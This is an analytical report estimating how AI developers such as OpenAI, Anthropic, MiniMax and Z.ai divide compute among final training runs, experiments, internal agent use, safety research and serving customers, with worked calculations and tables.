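MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could repeat the calculation.

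| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | January–December 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
| Release dates of models counted | April 2024–March 2025 | January–December 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share of spending | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
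| All other R&D compute | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |
| Final runs' share of operations, if they use chips twice as efficiently | 18% | 37% | 22% |

The last row is calculated from an assumed ratio. Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug and chips sit idle between runs. A dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations, so final runs take a larger share of operations than of spending. To reach half of all operations, MiniMax's final runs would have to be 3.4 times as efficient as the rest of its R&D, and OpenAI's more than nine times as efficient. The efficiency gap may be smaller than the ratio assumed in the table for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which also uses chips inefficiently.

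Z.ai's share is probably a little too high because its $216 million covers only fees to outside compute providers, and the company also owns and leases some equipment. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

### Why experiments take so much

Testing can use more compute than the final training run even without unusual waste. Suppose a company tests 300 ideas at a thousandth of the final run's compute, 100 of them again at a hundredth, and 30 at a twentieth, then does three rehearsals at 30 per cent. The four stages use 0.3, 1.0, 1.5 and 0.9 times as much compute as the final run, or 3.7 times as much in total, so the final run accounts for 21 per cent of all the compute used. If the company tests twice as many ideas at each of the first three stages but still does three rehearsals,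 the final run's share falls to 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the resulting shares are close to MiniMax's and Z.ai's.

Most of the ideas fail, but testing them can still save money. An improvement that cuts the cost of a $390 million run by 5 per cent saves about $20 million. If each test costs 1 per cent of the run, or about $4 million, testing breaks even when one idea in five works. The gain may also carry over to later models.

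A mistake in the final run also wastes far more compute than a mistake in a test. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes experiments as a way to be sure of the algorithm before committing to a long run. The article gives xAI's Grok 4 as a possible example of committing too early. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but it was not clearly better than smaller rivals, and some observers blamed a lack of algorithmic improvements.

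Companies also have trouble putting most of their chips into a single run. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would have used about half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. Training across several distant sites is less efficient, so the size of the largest data centre also limits the size of a run. The same buildings can hold many smaller jobs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

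### Whether followers can skip experiments

If leading companies spend heavily to find out what works, companies behind them should be able to copy their findings and put more of their own R&D compute into final runs. Ideas spread through papers, rumours and researchers who change jobs. A follower can also use distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

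MiniMax's 22.6 per cent seems to support the claim, unlike Z.ai's 12.3 per cent. But when Denain and Wu left the Hailuo models out of MiniMax's final runs, its share fell to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That figure understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because they could not remove the research behind Hailuo from the total. If that research took a third of MiniMax's R&D compute, in line with Hailuo's third of revenue, the share would be about 18 per cent. Any advantage MiniMax has as a follower is therefore small, and there may be none.

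The ratio is a weak test because copying can also reduce the compute needed for final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that of OpenAI's earlier o1 at a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵. If a follower's experiments and final run each use a tenth as much compute as the leader's, the final run's share of the total is the same for both companies.

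Outside final training runs, OpenAI spent about 41 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai. These two followers may have spent less partly because they learned from leaders, but they also had much smaller budgets and weaker models. A better test would compare how much R&D compute a leader and a follower each needed to reach the same capability, but the published figures don't allow this comparison.

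Followers still have good reasons to experiment. Epoch AI notes that a company can know a method exists without knowing how to make it work, and that a follower still has to build its own reinforcement learning tasks and train on them. A company that wants to overtake the leader also needs ideas the leader hasn't tried. Leaders' discoveries probably save followers some experiments, but evidently not enough to make final runs the larger part of their R&D compute.

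### What reinforcement learning changed

Until September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Researchers then found ways to make models reason at length before answering, which made extra post-training unusually valuable.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the effect with round numbers. Take a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Tripling the pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling the post-training costs another $4 million and helps at least as much. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods could match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training, cutting the bill from $202 million to $22 million. (The $200 million is only an illustration, and Epoch AI's inputs for GPT-4.5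 imply about twice as much.)

This explains how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 at many tasks with less training compute. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 might have produced something better still, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time and the experiment compute to do so. Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of good tasks and a lot of testing, and both the tests and the training take longer on a bigger model. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI wanted a new flagship by the summer of 2025.

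OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to serve. Epoch AI mentions this but doubts that it was decisive, because a company can train a large model and then distil it into a smaller one. No public evidence shows which reason mattered more. If experiment compute was the main constraint, GPT-5's final run was small partly because the research needed for a bigger one would have taken too much compute.

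Post-training couldn't remain a small share of training compute for long. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and from then on tripling post-training would take as much compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

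Reinforcement learning also makes final runs harder to count. A company can pre-train one model and release several versions of it, each with more post-training. Denain and Wu count the shared pre-training once, so a later version adds only its extra training. Counting the pre-training again for every version would overstate the total for final runs, and starting the count after it ended would leave it out. Utilisation during reinforcement learning is also uncertain, and the midpoints of Denain and Wu's two ranges for it differ by a factor of three, which would change the estimated cost by the same factor.

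### Estimates for 2026

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that no earlier OpenAI run had used so many, which is consistent with Epoch AI's upper figure of 100,000 GPUs for GPT-4.5.

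A rough estimate is still possible because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chips were Grace Blackwells, each equal to about 2.5 H100s. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) describes the chips as 100,000 server racks, but a rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, about ten times OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

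If 100,000 of these GPUs ran for 90 to 180 days at 30 per cent of their 16-bit peak, they performed 6 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. At $2 per H100-equivalent-hour, the run would have cost $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to R&D, as in 2025, Astra's final run used 4 to 9 per cent of the year's R&D compute. The length of the run and the 2026 split are assumptions, but even the higher cost would exceed half of R&D compute spending only if that spending were below $4.4 billion.

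For Anthropic, the evidence is thinner, because its accounts don't separate training from research. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post based on chip memory and data-centre capacity, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for pre-training what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. On H100s at 30 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, that would cost $2.4 billion in 16-bit arithmetic or $1.2 billion in 8-bit. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, so the run would equal at most 41 per cent of that spending in 16-bit or 20 per cent in 8-bit. The share would be lower if part of the run happened in 2025, as it may have.

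Nesov's figure is a guess, and it conflicts with You's forecast that no new pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ operations before 2027. But it shows why an analyst shouldn't apply OpenAI's 2024 share of 10 per cent to every company. A developer that trains an equally large model on a smaller R&D budget will spend a larger share of that budget on the final training run.

### What this means for forecasts

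The largest training run is a poor proxy for a company's research effort. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's flagship run shrank while its R&D compute grew by 60 to 80 per cent. The lower figure is based on 2025 spending of about $8 billion, and the higher one on the $9 billion that Epoch AI took from earlier projections.

Over longer periods, the size of the flagship training run and R&D spending may grow together. Assuming 30 per cent utilisation, training GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so Astra's run was perhaps three to six times as large. If half of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget went to R&D, its R&D spending would have grown about fivefold between 2024 and 2026. Much of the growth in the flagship run came after GPT-5, so a forecaster who measured from GPT-5 to Astra would probably overestimate how fast research was growing.

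A forecaster can more safely estimate R&D compute from the company's total compute and the share left after serving, and then estimate the final run separately. The size of the final run depends on how many chips the company can use together, how long it will wait, and whether pre-training or reinforcement learning offers the better return. For a company that publishes nothing about its training, a reasonable starting range for the final run is 5 to 25 per cent of annual R&D spending. The upper half is more likely in a year when the company trains an unusually large model.

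## Estimating how much compute goes to internal use

Company accounts don't separate internal use from experiments, and no company is known to publish its share of compute. In November 2026, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, was still urging AI companies to report regularly how they use their compute and to let outside auditors check the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have, however, published figures on how much their staff use AI agents, and an outsider can turn these into a rough share of compute:

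internal share = people × average use per person at API prices × cost per dollar of API price ÷ total compute spending

API prices are the rates per token that a company charges customers whose software calls its models directly. OpenAI's figures help estimate the second term, but the other three require outside evidence or an assumption.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agent use in the company's research organisation. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the total human working time.

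OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most of their use of coding agents but omit some because the tools change quickly.

Nearly all of this growth came within 2026. In a blog post also called *Research acceleration*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily use. Use stayed near zero through February, reached about $50 in April and $150 in June, leveled off into July and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a higher price per token. But the agents were also doing more work, since their running time at least tripled between the start of June and mid-August.

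OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by task, using Epoch AI's list of research activities. In January, most tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. Some of the technical help seems to have replaced help from colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments reported lower attendance, and one stopped holding them.

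The mix of tasks affects how much compute an hour of agent time needs. An agent monitoring a training run may stay active all night and write very little, whereas one rewriting a large program produces tokens continuously.

### From two points to an average

Estimating the total requires the mean use per researcher, but OpenAI published only the median and the 90th percentile. Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would leave out most of the total, because a few people use far more than everyone else.

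One way to fill the gap is to assume that use follows a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of each person's use follows the familiar bell curve. Such curves often fit quantities that vary by large multiples, such as incomes. Two points are enough to fix the curve. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the middle, so:

standard deviation of the logarithm = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.2816 = 1.92

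mean = 600 × e^(1.92² ÷ 2) ≈ $3,800 a day

Over 250 working days, that comes to about $0.9 billion a year at API prices for every 1,000 researchers. Using the median instead gives $0.15 billion. If agents were used as heavily at weekends as on weekdays, the annual figure would be up to 46 per cent higher.

The result depends heavily on the heaviest users, about whom OpenAI published nothing. On this curve, the top 10 per cent of researchers account for 74 per cent of all use, the top 1 per cent for 34 per cent and the bottom half for only 3 per cent. In an organisation of 1,500, a third of the total would come from 15 people, each using nearly $130,000 a day. Somebody running hundreds of agents could use that much, but no published figure shows that anyone does.

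The bottom 90% of researchers contribute about $990 a day to the mean. The top 10% contribute a tenth of their own average, so readers can easily work out how other assumptions about that group would change the result.

| Average daily use in the top tenth | Mean for all researchers | Annual total per 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 (the minimum) | $1,700 | $0.4 billion |
| $20,000 | $3,000 | $0.7 billion |
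| $27,800 (lognormal curve) | $3,800 | $0.9 billion |
| $42,000 | $5,200 | $1.3 billion |

Even without assuming a distribution, the published figures imply a mean of at least $940. That would be the mean if the lower half used nothing, the next 40 per cent used exactly $600 and the top tenth used exactly $7,000. The figures don't set an upper limit on the mean. The lognormal estimate could also be too low, because OpenAI put the 90th percentile at "more than" $7,000. If it were $8,000, the lognormal mean would rise to $4,600.

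The agents' running time provides a rough check on the $3,800 mean. Spread over 3.1 agent-workdays, it comes to about $150 an hour for each agent. At $50 per million output tokens, the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, that would buy 3 million tokens an hour, or more than 800 a second. Most large models generate output more slowly than that. But input tokens also cost money, and agents use many of them because each step usually sends the model the record of earlier steps. A mean of $3,800 is therefore possible, but the check gives some reason to favor lower estimates over higher ones.

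### From API prices to a share of compute

The $600 a day is what OpenAI could have charged a customer for the same tokens at its API prices. Fortune (2026) described it as computing costs, but as The Rundown AI pointed out, published API rates don't show what OpenAI pays to run the work. The API price includes a margin that helps pay for research and other expenses.

The closest public figure to the ratio of cost to API price is serving cost per dollar of revenue. This was about 15 cents for Anthropic's paying customers in the first half of 2026 and about 62 cents for OpenAI's customers in 2025, presumably including free ones. Both figures may overstate the ratio, because subscribers and large customers often pay less per token than the API list price. They could also understate it, because a new model may run less efficiently for staff than it does after months of tuning for customers.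 If researchers were already using Astra in August, OpenAI also had to choose a price for a model that was not yet on sale.

The table below uses the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to spending in 2026 as the figure for total compute. The number of researchers is an assumption, because OpenAI's report doesn't give one. For comparison, Inc. Russia puts Anthropic's entire staff at more than 3,500. Anyone with a better count of OpenAI's researchers can adjust the result in proportion.

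| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (assumed) | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Mean daily use at API prices | $1,700 | $3,800 | $5,200 |
| Annual use at API prices | $0.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Cost per dollar of API price | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.62 |
| Annual cost | $0.06 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Share of all compute | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Share of R&D compute, if R&D takes half | 0.3% | 1.7% | 8% |

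The low and high columns each combine three inputs that err in the same direction, so the true share is more likely to be near the middle. At the middle values for use and cost, OpenAI would need about 18,000 researchers for their agents to use 10 per cent of its compute. For internal use to have reached that share in August, either the heaviest users must have consumed far more than the lognormal curve implies, or a great deal of internal use must have happened outside the research organisation.

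The table annualises a rate from mid-August. Going by the chart that Willison described, the median researcher's use from January to August averaged about a fifth of its August level, so internal use took a smaller share of the compute OpenAI consumed over those months than the table shows. The share could also rise quickly. Median use grew about fourfold between June and late August, and two more fourfold increases would bring the middle estimate to about 14 per cent if total compute stayed the same.

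### Agent hours at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are in hours and numbers of agents, which are harder to convert into compute. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, a Financial Express article on the same study, reports that the ratio in Anthropic's research organisations was 19 to one and that agent hours across the company had overtaken human hours in March.

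Anthropic's ratio of 19 and OpenAI's 3.1 may not measure the same thing. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that in interactive sessions, Claude spends about 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person. An agent generates no tokens while it waits. If Anthropic's agent hours include this waiting and OpenAI's don't, 19 hours contain only about 3.8 hours of work, and the two research organisations have similar ratios.

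For the same reason, agent hours are a poor measure of how much human work agents replace. An agent may finish in minutes what would take a person a day, or spend a night on an approach that fails. OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's two ratios help fill a gap in the OpenAI estimate, which leaves out everyone outside research. If researchers work a quarter of all employee hours at Anthropic, they account for 19 × 0.25 = 4.75 of the six agent hours, or 79 per cent. If they work a fifth, they account for 63 per cent. Internal use by the whole company would then be 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the research organisation. The same multiples would raise OpenAI's middle estimate from 0.8 to a little over 1 per cent of all compute, and its high estimate from 4 to about 6 per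 cent.

That adjustment may soon be out of date, because other staff are starting to use agents too. Financial Express reports that coding sessions among Anthropic's non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026.

#### Thirty thousand agents at a time

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three kinds of figures that AI companies could publish: how much R&D their AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic included its own figures for each. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's main internal platform, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

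If an average of 30,000 agents were running around the clock, they ran for about 5 million hours a week. A staff of 3,500 working 40 hours each works 140,000 hours, so there were about 36 agent hours for every staff hour, six times the ratio for interactive agents. Most of the 30,000 were therefore probably working without a person in the conversation, unless that was the number running only at busy times.

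OpenAI's figures suggest a price for those hours. Dividing its mean daily use by 3.1 agent-workdays gives about $70 an hour at API prices if the top tenth used only the minimum, or $150 if use follows the lognormal curve. Over a quarter, 30,000 agents would run for 66 million hours. At Anthropic's serving cost of 15 to 19 cents per dollar of revenue, those hours would cost $0.7 billion to $1.9 billion. That is 7 to 19 per cent of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

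That range assumes that the agents worked constantly. If they spent 80 per cent of the time waiting, as in interactive sessions, the range would fall to between 1 and 4 per cent. The Indian Express also reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, each of which a monitoring system screened first. With 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. At $150 an hour, each decision would cost more than $3 at API prices, which seems too much for a routine step such as opening a file or running a test. The lower range is more likely, because the slow pace is consistent with agents spending much of their time waiting for people or for jobs to finish.

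The estimate is weaker than OpenAI's because it uses another company's cost per hour, and the two companies may use models of very different sizes. It also covers only one platform. But even its upper end leaves most of Anthropic's compute for other purposes.

Another of Anthropic's figures, widely reported in September, is that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work. Mint explains that this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and that Anthropic built the measure from internal records such as Slack messages. The figure is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show what share of compute those tasks use. A task that Claude leads may need only a few dollars' worth of tokens, while a training run led by people may cost a billion dollars.

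### Safety work's share

Anthropic also estimated that about 6 per cent of its compute for AI R&D went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes this work as including alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (examining how they work inside) and evaluations. At second-quarter spending levels, 6 per cent of R&D compute would cost about $17 million a week.

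Press accounts differ on what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. Infobae, The Indian Express and Mint report it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports it as AI-driven R&D's share of AI R&D compute. If EconoTimes is right, the 12 per cent would almost amount to a published figure for internal use.

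EconoTimes is probably mistaken. Infobae says that 12 per cent of the agent-guided compute went to safety projects, and the other two outlets agree. The mistake would be easy to make, because Mint wrote "For AI-driven AI R&D, the share was about 12%", and a reader who missed the sentence before it could take "the share" to mean the share that went to AI-driven R&D. An analyst shouldn't use 12 per cent as an estimate of internal use.

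Taken together, though, the two percentages do put a limit on how much compute AI-driven R&D can use. Suppose it takes a fraction x of all R&D compute, and safety takes a fraction s of the rest. Then:

0.12x + s(1 − x) = 0.06

Safety work's share of the rest, s, can't be less than zero, so AI-driven R&D's share of the total, x, can't be more than a half. If s were 4 per cent, x would be 25 per cent, and if s were 5 per cent, x would be 14 per cent. Rounding also affects the upper limit on x, which would be 57 per cent if the unrounded figures were 6.5 and 11.5 per cent.

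This is a generous upper bound on internal use. Infobae's phrase, compute guided by AI agents, suggests that the category includes experiments that agents direct as well as the tokens they read and write, in which case the agents' own inference is only part of it. But the category may leave out agents that work under close human direction, so the figure isn't a strict upper bound on all internal use.

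Safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, as Infobae notes. If people direct most of the large training runs, those runs would lower safety's share of total compute without changing its share of AI-driven work. Safety's larger share of AI-driven work therefore doesn't show that agents favour safety projects.

The 6 per cent figure comes from a single week, so one large training run starting or stopping can change it. It also depends on how Anthropic classifies its work. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. A rival that split such work evenly would report a higher safety share for the same research.

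### Experiments that agents launch

Every estimate so far counts only the inference that runs the agents, not the experiments they launch, which can easily use more compute. Suppose an agent works on an experiment for two hours, using inference priced at $150 an hour through the API. If each dollar of API usage costs the company 30 cents to serve, that inference costs it $90. The experiment then runs on 64 H100s for ten hours, which costs $1,280 at $2 per chip-hour. Counting the experiment as internal use would raise the total from $90 to $1,370, about 15 times as much.

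Internal use can therefore take a small share of compute even if agents affect how the company spends much of the rest. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since its data began in January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of its coding agents, but OpenAI's compute also grew over the period, so researchers might have run more experiments anyway.

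To measure the agents' wider effect, an outsider would need to know which jobs they launched. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies keep a log linking each agent session to the R&D jobs it starts, and each job to the agent that started it. A company could then report compute for the agents' inference separately from compute for their experiments.

Companies may use the same words for different things in future disclosures. Dean and Larsen define "internal inference" to include evaluations and reinforcement learning rollouts as well as coding agents. Rollouts alone could use far more compute than coding agents, so a company might report that internal inference takes 20 or 30 per cent of its compute while its staff's agents take 1 per cent. Their article also includes invented splits, such as 64 per cent for capabilities research and 19 per cent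 for customers, to show what a disclosure might look like. These splits have no separate line for internal use.

Spending data can mislead in a similar way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes capital's share of AI R&D spending as one measure of automation. Compute is a capital cost and salaries are a labour cost, so the share rises when a company buys agent time instead of hiring, but it also rises when the company gives the same researchers more chips for experiments. At OpenAI in 2026, a 2 per cent increase in R&D compute would have added about as much to capital spending as all the research organisation's agents did, according to the middle estimate.

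## How companies decide who gets the compute

A company gets the most from a fixed pool of chips when the last chip assigned to each use adds the same value. Suppose the last 1,000 chips serving customers bring in $6,000 an hour, while the last 1,000 running experiments will probably add $4,000 an hour to future income. Moving 1,000 chips from experiments to customers gains $2,000 an hour. Each further move gains less, because the remaining customers pay less and the company has to give up more promising experiments, until the two values are equal and moving more chips gains nothing.

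Public figures give averages, which can be far from what one more chip would earn. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.84 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, or about $5.50 after partners' fees and marketing. If the customers it lacked the compute to serve would have paid as much as the others, it gave up about $5.50 in sales for each dollar of compute it kept for R&D, so it must have expected the research to be worth at least that much. It probably gave up less, because many of the unserved requests would have come from free users or people willing to pay less.

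### The cheapest split between training and inference

The rule gives an exact answer in a simple case. More training makes a model better, and so does more computation on each request, for example when the model reasons for longer or produces several answers and picks the best. Let T be training compute and I the compute for inference, and suppose that performance P equals Tᵃ × Iᵇ, where a and b measure how much each kind of compute helps. A company that wants a given performance for the least total compute can write I in terms of T and find where T + I is lowest:

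I = P^(1/b) × T^(−a/b)

d(T + I)/dT = 1 − (a/b) × (I/T) = 0

T/I = a/b

Below this ratio, extra training saves more compute on inference than it uses, and above it, extra training saves less than it uses. The same ratio also gives a company with a fixed budget the best performance.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses this result to argue that companies should devote comparable amounts of compute to training and inference. The article starts from the apparent coincidence that a year of serving took about as much compute as training a model. OpenAI was then producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Companies trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference.

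To explain this, Epoch AI draws on a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson of techniques that trade one kind of compute for the other. As a rule of thumb, each technique can cut training or inference compute tenfold if the company uses somewhat more than ten times as much of the other. Epoch AI rounds the increase to exactly tenfold, which makes a equal to b. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference can then get the same performance with 10 for each, which cuts its total from 101 to 20.

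The exact exchange rate matters little. If ten times as much training cut inference by 99 per cent, a would be twice b, and a company with 300 units of compute should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. An even split would waste about 6 per cent of the compute. When a equals b, giving one use twice as much compute as the other takes 6 per cent more in total than the best split, and giving it ten times as much takes 74 per cent more. The argument is therefore good evidence against a very lopsided split, but a company can't use it to decide whether training should get 40 or 60 per cent.

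It also implies that a company that gains customers should put more compute into training, because that compute is spread over more requests. If a equals b and the number of requests rises tenfold, the company can keep the same performance with the least total compute by training about 3.2 times as much and using 3.2 times less inference on each request. Total inference then also rises about 3.2-fold, so the split between training and inference stays even.

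The argument requires the trade-off to exist at the company's current split, and Epoch AI thinks this assumption is the most likely to fail. A company that has already used every known way to save inference may still spend most of its compute budget on serving. The article also assumes that companies can foresee demand, and it doesn't account for how chip memory limits inference. Its conclusion applies better to spending than to the number of computing operations, because chips usually run at higher utilisation in training.

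#### Adding experiments and internal use

In Epoch AI's argument, T is the compute used to train the model that customers use, so it excludes experiments. OpenAI's final training runs for 2024 cost about $0.5 billion and its serving cost $1.8 billion, which is within a factor of four. Its other R&D compute cost $4.5 billion. The roughly even split between R&D and serving in 2025 therefore differs from the parity Epoch AI predicted. If final runs took a tenth of R&D compute that year, serving cost ten times as much as those runs, which is at the edge of what the argument allows.

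A successful experiment can lower the cost of training and inference for many later models, which gives the company an advantage until rivals copy the idea or something better replaces it. How much to spend on experiments depends on how long that advantage will last. A formula for one model's performance doesn't include this, even if an analyst adds experiments as a third factor, Eᶜ, which would make the cheapest split T : I : E = a : b : c.

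Internal use consumes inference but produces code and experiments, so it belongs with neither I nor T. It also gives the company a second reason to train a better model, because a better model improves the company's own agents as well as the product it sells.

### Customers now or better models later

Serving a customer brings in money at once, whereas an experiment may pay off in a year or not at all. The case for giving compute to customers is strongest when a company has promised to buy a lot of it. Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*, report that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to deals it largely cannot back out of. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's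 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, so if Anthropic turns them away today, it may lose sales for years.

Anthropic had enough cash to pay for compute in the short run without more revenue. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, nearly 15 times its compute bill for the previous six months. Another billion dollars in sales would have barely changed how many chips it could get that summer. The case for needing more revenue is stronger over several years. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. At that rate, the reserve would last about 15 months.

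Users also provide feedback. Their complaints and abandoned sessions show where a model fails, and a company may train on some of their conversations. A large sample is enough for most of this, so although feedback is a good reason to have many users, it is a weak reason to answer every request.

The case for research is that a better model raises the income from every chip that serves it. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, treats compute decisions this way. According to valley.town's *Compute 파워가 전부다*, a Korean write-up of an interview with him, all the company's decisions rest on the premise that "frontier intelligence", meaning the most capable models, has a very high marginal return. At its revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would recover the $5.9 billion or more it spent on R&D compute if the resulting models raised sales by 18 per cent for a year, ignoring other costs.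 That is a modest rise for a company whose sales grew 14-fold in a year, although nobody outside the company knows how much of that growth came from better models.

Those gains depend on what rivals do. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's in practical use. Each company therefore has a reason to keep up its research while the others do, even if all of them would earn more for a time by serving more customers. The same newsletter reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

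#### Automated research as a business plan

On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", and it claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a possible future stage in which agents can build and train models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the prospectus also warns that models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them.

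A company with this plan has reason to give its own agents more compute than their current output justifies. If the agents help build a better model, that model can do better research on the next one. But the plan doesn't specify what share of compute they should get, and its effect on the split was still small in 2026. The agents on Anthropic's main internal platform probably used between 1 and 4 per cent of the company's compute, so most of the compute the plan required went to experiments and training.

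When a company doesn't have enough compute to serve all its customers, the tokens its staff use cost it what customers would have paid, so the API price is a reasonable measure of the cost of internal use. At $600 a day, the agents used by OpenAI's median researcher would cost about $150,000 a year in lost sales. When chips would otherwise sit idle, the same tokens cost little more than the electricity.

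SpaceX rents some of its chips to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month while training its own model, Grok 5, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). If SpaceX puts its chips where they are worth the most, it expected the rented chips to earn more from Anthropic than they would add to Grok.

Estimates of future income give a company little help in deciding how much compute to give work that it does for other reasons. Anthropic tells investors that it must divide limited funds between compute, staff and safety, and that the returns on safety work are unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The amount of compute for safety research will depend heavily on how much decision-makers value that research for its own sake.

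### Who makes the decision

Anthropic holds daily meetings to allocate compute between model development, internal use and customers, according to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a podcast interview.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described ranking projects under a hard compute budget. According to Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, the two highest-ranked products were a personal assistant and a work agent for difficult problems, and OpenAI lacked the compute to support both fully. It had also moved compute from its video generator, Sora, to its reasoning models.

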